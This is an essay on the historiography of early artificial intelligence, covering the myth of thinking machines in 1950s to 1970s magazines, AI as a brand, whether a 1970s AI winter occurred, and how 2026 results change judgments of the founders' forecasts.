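Simone Natale and Andrea Ballatore tried to find out how belief in thinking machines survived the disappointments. In *Imagining the thinking machine* (2017) they call the belief a technological myth, a story about technology that people repeat in many settings, whether or not it is true. They gathered 1,240 articles from Scientific American (1950 to 1975) and about 600 from New Scientist (from its first issue in 1956 to 1975), two magazines read by scientists and engineers. They read about 100 articles from each closely.

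Natale and Ballatore found three habits among writers, including borrowing words from biology and psychology. In 1950, for example, the neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter suggested that computer engineers had copied their own brains without realising it. In 1971 New Scientist ran the headline "Japanese Robot Has Real Feeling" above a report on a robot with a sense of touch.

Writers also responded to present failures by predicting future successes. In 1964, one contributor was confident that within twenty years a single computer would control traffic in the busier parts of a city. A 1960 article suggested that AI might help cure cancer, on the grounds that cancer could be defined as an error in a feedback system.

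Natale and Ballatore argue that controversy also helped the myth of AI, because every attack drew more attention to the subject. In 1951 the physicist Louis Ridenour calculated that a vacuum-tube machine as complex as the brain would need a skyscraper to house it and Niagara Falls to power and cool it. Critics kept raising such objections through the years of greatest optimism. Natale and Ballatore therefore reject the usual account, in which criticism follows only when the hype fails. They compare AI with parapsychology, where believers and debunkers give each other reasons to continue.

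The study is right about the timing, since Bellman's complaint of 1958 and Taube's book of 1961 both came early. It also corrects Martin's picture of engineers struggling against an excitable press, because researchers wrote many of the boldest articles.

It is much harder to show that criticism kept the myth alive. If both praise and criticism strengthen a myth, nothing a magazine prints can count against the theory. A comparison with a technology that attracted little argument and then faded would be a fairer test. Natale and Ballatore also chose the 200 articles for their relevance and give no counts for the three habits, so a reader can't tell how common each was or whether it changed between 1955 and 1975. They deliberately treat true and false beliefs alike, which is reasonable in a study of myths but means they cannot measure how far the promises exceeded the results.

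The arguments in these magazines were mainly about whether a thinking machine was possible. Natale and Ballatore mention worries about jobs, but machines taking control is not one of the main patterns they describe. Fear of a takeover seems to have been less common in what scientists and engineers read than in Life magazine or films, although nobody has counted how often it appeared in each.

### Artificial intelligence as a brand

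On *AI History Project*, his page about a forthcoming book, Haigh describes AI as a brand because he sees very little technical continuity among the things people have called AI since the 1950s. The methods, uses and sponsors all changed, but the promise of a revolution about ten years away remained. He says he doesn't mean the word as an insult and that all academic disciplines are brands to some extent.

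One of his examples in Communications of the ACM is route finding. A*, the search method that Needham had cited against Lighthill, came out in 1968 and helped Shakey plan its path. The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra had already published a closely related method. Of the two, only A* became famous as AI, because it came from a robot laboratory and Dijkstra had no connection with the field. Later theorem-proving programs were far better than the Logic Theorist, but their programmers didn't claim to imitate human thought and often didn't call the work AI.

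The name "artificial intelligence" worked as a brand, which helps explain how the promise outlived so many failures. It connected small results, such as a proof in elementary logic, with the much larger aim of building a mind. Researchers kept the name even when they abandoned methods that had disappointed people.

The argument is less convincing as an explanation of early funding. Emily Bender makes the strongest version of it in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an encyclopedia article that calls the term "artificial intelligence" marketing from its first use. In her account, McCarthy needed a label that would cover several unrelated projects, appeal to the Rockefeller Foundation, and keep Wiener at a distance. If the term was marketing, it was not very effective. The foundation gave a little over half of what McCarthy had asked for, and Morison complained that the subject was hard to grasp.

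Newell and Simon already had Air Force money, and according to the National Research Council they went to Dartmouth to report on "complex information processing". Michie built a department around "machine intelligence". The label "artificial intelligence" probably helped the field more later, when universities were creating courses and students were choosing them.

Bender also complains that McCarthy and his colleagues avoided defending their central idea by calling it a conjecture. That seems unfair, because an untested idea is a conjecture. The article is more persuasive on science fiction. Audiences already know thinking machines from stories, and Bender argues that this familiarity makes scientists' serious claims about them easier to accept. Haigh likewise writes that the promises drew on older myths. If they are right, frightening films may have made the promises more believable, since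 someone who had watched HAL plot against its crew might find a modest talking program easier to imagine. Neither Bender nor Haigh offers evidence of this from audiences.

Haigh writes that early AI failed to achieve "any of its primary goals" but that its by-products may well have repaid what sponsors spent. Military sponsors who had paid for a machine that could reason about battles did not get one, but the research did produce better ways to write software. McCarthy promoted time-sharing and invented garbage collection, which automatically recovers memory that a program no longer needs. The National Research Council traces the influence of Lisp and its memory management through to Java, which is still widely used.

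### Was there an AI winter in the 1970s?

Historians agree that funding for AI and interest in it dropped sharply in the late 1980s. Many popular accounts also describe an earlier AI winter, from about 1974 to 1980, and attribute it to Lighthill's report and cuts at DARPA. In a December 2023 column, Haigh argued that this first winter never happened.

His main evidence is the membership of SIGART, the AI special interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American computing society.

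| | 1969 | 1973 | Mid-1978 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIGART members | About 620 | 1,241 | 3,500 |
| Average yearly growth since the previous figure | | About 19% | About 23% |

SIGART grew slightly faster in the supposed winter than before it. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50 percent between 1969 and 1978, and by 1978 one in eleven of its members had joined SIGART. Haigh also used Google's Ngram Viewer, which shows how often a phrase appears in a large collection of books. Use of "artificial intelligence" stalled for a few years in the mid-1960s, supposedly the golden age, then grew steadily from 1970 to 1980. Use of "cybernetics" and "automata" declined sharply over the 1970s. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the international AI conference of 1977, and American researchers founded a national association in 1979.

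These figures rule out a general loss of interest but provide little evidence about funding at the leading laboratories. A programmer at an insurance company could join SIGART to get its newsletter, and the group's bulletin described many of the people interested in AI as a "diffuse set" of researchers and developers in other fields. The word count also includes mentions by critics, so Weizenbaum's attacks on artificial intelligence raised it whenever he used the term.

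Haigh concedes much of this, and his position is weaker than the title of his column suggests. He writes that people at the most visible sites may have been suffering, and in an earlier column he said that by the early 1970s broken promises were making governments reluctant to support some of the best-known projects. TWiT's *Why "Artificial Intelligence" Is Mostly a Marketing Term*, a broadcaster's summary of an interview he gave in January 2026, reports that he described a funding "frost" at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon.

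The evidence about funding is thin and mixed. Moravec remembered that ARPA decided to teach some researchers a lesson and cut contracts worth $2 million a year "to almost nothing". In the passage Garvey quotes, Moravec doesn't name the laboratories, and he was recalling events from about 20 years earlier. The National Research Council reports that the Stanford Research Institute drew heavy criticism, despite its real achievements, because ARPA's expectations had changed.

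Nils Nilsson, one of the inventors of A*, however, wrote in his history that the promise of useful applications "sustained overall funding levels" from government and industry. Muehlhauser notes that Nilsson called the years from 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes". Nilsson's testimony is better evidence here than the membership figures because he worked at one of the laboratories that a winter should have hurt most.

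Both memories could be accurate. If total funding had stayed level while the number of people in the field rose as fast as SIGART's membership, funding per person would have fallen by nearly two thirds. American consumer prices also rose by almost half between 1973 and 1978. This is only an illustration, because many of the new members had no grants, but it shows how a growing field could feel poor to the people who had once had most of the money.

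The best British evidence comes from Michie, who wrote in 1990 of colleagues who had "stayed in Britain through the ensuing 'AI winter'" after the Lighthill report. He was hardly neutral, but the closing of his robot project and the loss of confidence that followed fit the description.

His remark is also an early use of the phrase for the 1970s. In 1984 the AI researcher Drew McDermott warned a conference panel that excessive expectations might "eventually result in disaster" within about five years. According to TWiT, Haigh notes that speakers in those early discussions mentioned no previous winter, and that insiders, especially at MIT, applied the name to the 1970s only in the 1990s.

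| Account | Description of the period | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Crevier | "Older and wiser" by the end of the 1970s | Interviews and research results |
| Nilsson | "Boomtimes" from 1975 to 1985 | His own experience and the growth of applications |
| Michie | An "AI winter" in Britain after Lighthill | His own experience |
| Garvey | A first winter after ARPA cut its funding | Moravec's and Feigenbaum's memories |
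| Haigh | Steady growth, with trouble at a few elite sites | Membership and word counts |

Some recent writers still repeat the older version. Bender sensibly notes that "winter" is the researchers' own complaint, and that work on practical problems continued under other names. But Bender also writes in the same article that American AI funding fell significantly after the ALPAC report of 1966, though that report covered only machine translation.

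On the present evidence, Britain had an AI winter, some prominent American projects lost funding, and the field as a whole kept growing. Inflation-adjusted figures for ARPA's payments to each laboratory in every year from 1965 to 1980 could settle most of the remaining questions. None of these historians appears to have published such a series.

### Falling expectations

AI researchers became less ambitious in the 1970s, even if the field didn't shrink. Muehlhauser dates the peak of AI hype to between 1956 and 1973, and found that few experts afterwards discussed a human-level machine as something to expect in the medium term. Danny Hillis, later a computer designer, told McCorduck that MIT's laboratory was in "explosive growth" when he visited as a first-year student in 1974, but that "the problems were looking more difficult" by the time he joined it as a graduate student a few years later.

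Textbooks changed in the same way. Haigh writes in *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, the last of his columns, that references to Turing's test and to superhuman machines disappeared from them. Patrick Winston opened his 1977 book by saying that AI aimed to make computers more useful and to understand the principles behind intelligence. Researchers who no longer expected human-level machines in the near future had less reason to expect an imminent takeover. No survey of the time measured whether the public's fear fell along with the experts' hopes.

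Muehlhauser also thinks later writers exaggerated the hype, and his examples are Simon's sentence about "any work" and Minsky's disputed quotation. But he accepts that some of the earliest researchers were very optimistic. Part of his evidence is Moravec's 1988 claim that McCarthy founded the Stanford project with the "then-plausible goal" of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade. That claim also needs some caution, because Moravec wasn't at Stanford in 1963, and by the 1970s McCarthy was telling reporters that it might take 500 years. McCarthy could have been more hopeful when he started, but a proposal or letter from 1963 would be better evidence than a book published 25 years later.

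Muehlhauser's dates for the peak are an impression he formed after reading or skimming several histories and tracing many forecasts to their original sources. He said he would like to know whether other readers reached the same view. Participants wrote some of those histories, so his account isn't fully independent of theirs. His work is strongest where he compares a famous quotation with its source.

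### Judging the 1960s after 2026

Almost all these verdicts date from before the results of 2026. In his slides, Haigh calls AI "a discipline named after its unobtainable objective". *Thomas Haigh*, a page about his project from the Vienna research institute IWM, describes the history of AI as that of an "unfulfilled promise". In his February 2025 column, Haigh wrote that disappointment was the main theme of AI's history before the 2010s.

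Nobody can reasonably call the founders' aims unobtainable any longer. In 2026 AI systems proved several of the most famous open conjectures in mathematics, and by the end of the year they could often finish programming work that would take a skilled person a day or more. Machines are now very good at using language and solving problems once reserved for people, both aims of the Dartmouth proposal, and they do a growing share of the research that produces their successors.

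The dates were still wrong. In 1960 Simon gave "much less than 25 years" for machines that could replace people in every function of an organisation, and 1985 passed without them. Their arrival 40 years late would not make him a good forecaster. He had based his confidence on the heuristic programs of the 1950s, which did not develop into the systems of 2026.

Haigh compares the older and newer methods of AI in a table. In the older AI, people wrote the rules, stored knowledge explicitly and had the machine search for an answer. In the newer kind, a network trains itself on a large amount of data and makes statistical predictions, with its knowledge spread over millions of connections. Elsewhere in Communications of the ACM, he writes that the approaches that dominated from the 1960s to the 1980s owed "nothing whatsoever" to statistics or probability.

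The main line of work at MIT, Carnegie, Stanford and Edinburgh did not lead to these results, but some early researchers did build learning programs. Samuel's checkers program used a running statistic to adjust its weights, and Rosenblatt's perceptron was an early neural network. The older methods are also still in use, since mathematicians check the new proofs with programs that follow explicit logical rules.

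The Dartmouth conjecture held that people could describe intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Nobody has produced such a description. Engineers instead built systems that learned from examples to do tasks that require intelligence, and they still can't fully explain how those systems work. The founders correctly expected machines to do such tasks, but they were largely wrong about what people would have to understand first.

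Haigh's last column shows how quickly a judgment about AI can become outdated. He altered a well-known probability puzzle in six ways, changing a word or two each time so that the usual answer no longer applied, and ChatGPT gave the usual answer every time. This was a fair test of the program he used. But he then argued that language models were unlikely to produce new ideas, and that a technology so good at "faking intelligence" was probably a poor foundation for real intelligence. Within two years systems built on language models were proving new theorems, so Haigh had made much the same mistake as Dreyfus in the 1960s.

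Success also changes which parts of the past seem important. Lindquist (2026), in *Weird A.I.*, argues that historians have presented computing as a project of calculation and control and neglected the builders of early neural networks, who deliberately allowed for intuition and emotion. Rosenblatt said in 1958 that the brain worked "intuitively, rather than analytically", and he meant the perceptron to do the same. Lindquist adds that scholars have avoided the rebel robots of popular fiction in favor of war and logic. This is a good correction, and it may help explain why *Life* chose the perceptron for its most ominous passage in 1961, since a machine that works by intuition is harder to predict than one that follows a list of instructions.

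Yet a historian writing in 1980 had good reason to give Rosenblatt less space. A citation study that Haigh mentions found that researchers in the 1970s and 1980s cited work on neural networks much less often than work on symbolic AI. Rosenblatt looks central today because neural networks later became the dominant approach to AI.

Luc Steels, Ann Dooms and Remi van Trijp try to avoid this problem in *History of Ideas in the Science of AI* (2026). They describe AI's history as many lines of research that combine, fade and sometimes return, rather than as a steady series of breakthroughs. Their university in Brussels, VUB (2026), says they want different theories and methods to coexist because they fear that today's dominant approach is crowding out the others. On this view, it is risky to call any line of work from the 1960s a permanent failure, since the perceptron looked like one for years.

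Their approach is less useful for judging the people who had to decide at the time. An official at ARPA in 1974 could not have known that neural networks would succeed, and giving more money to the existing laboratories would probably not have produced the results of 2026 much sooner. Today's systems learned from an enormous quantity of text, and the computer MIT's researchers used in 1963 could not have held most novels in its main memory.
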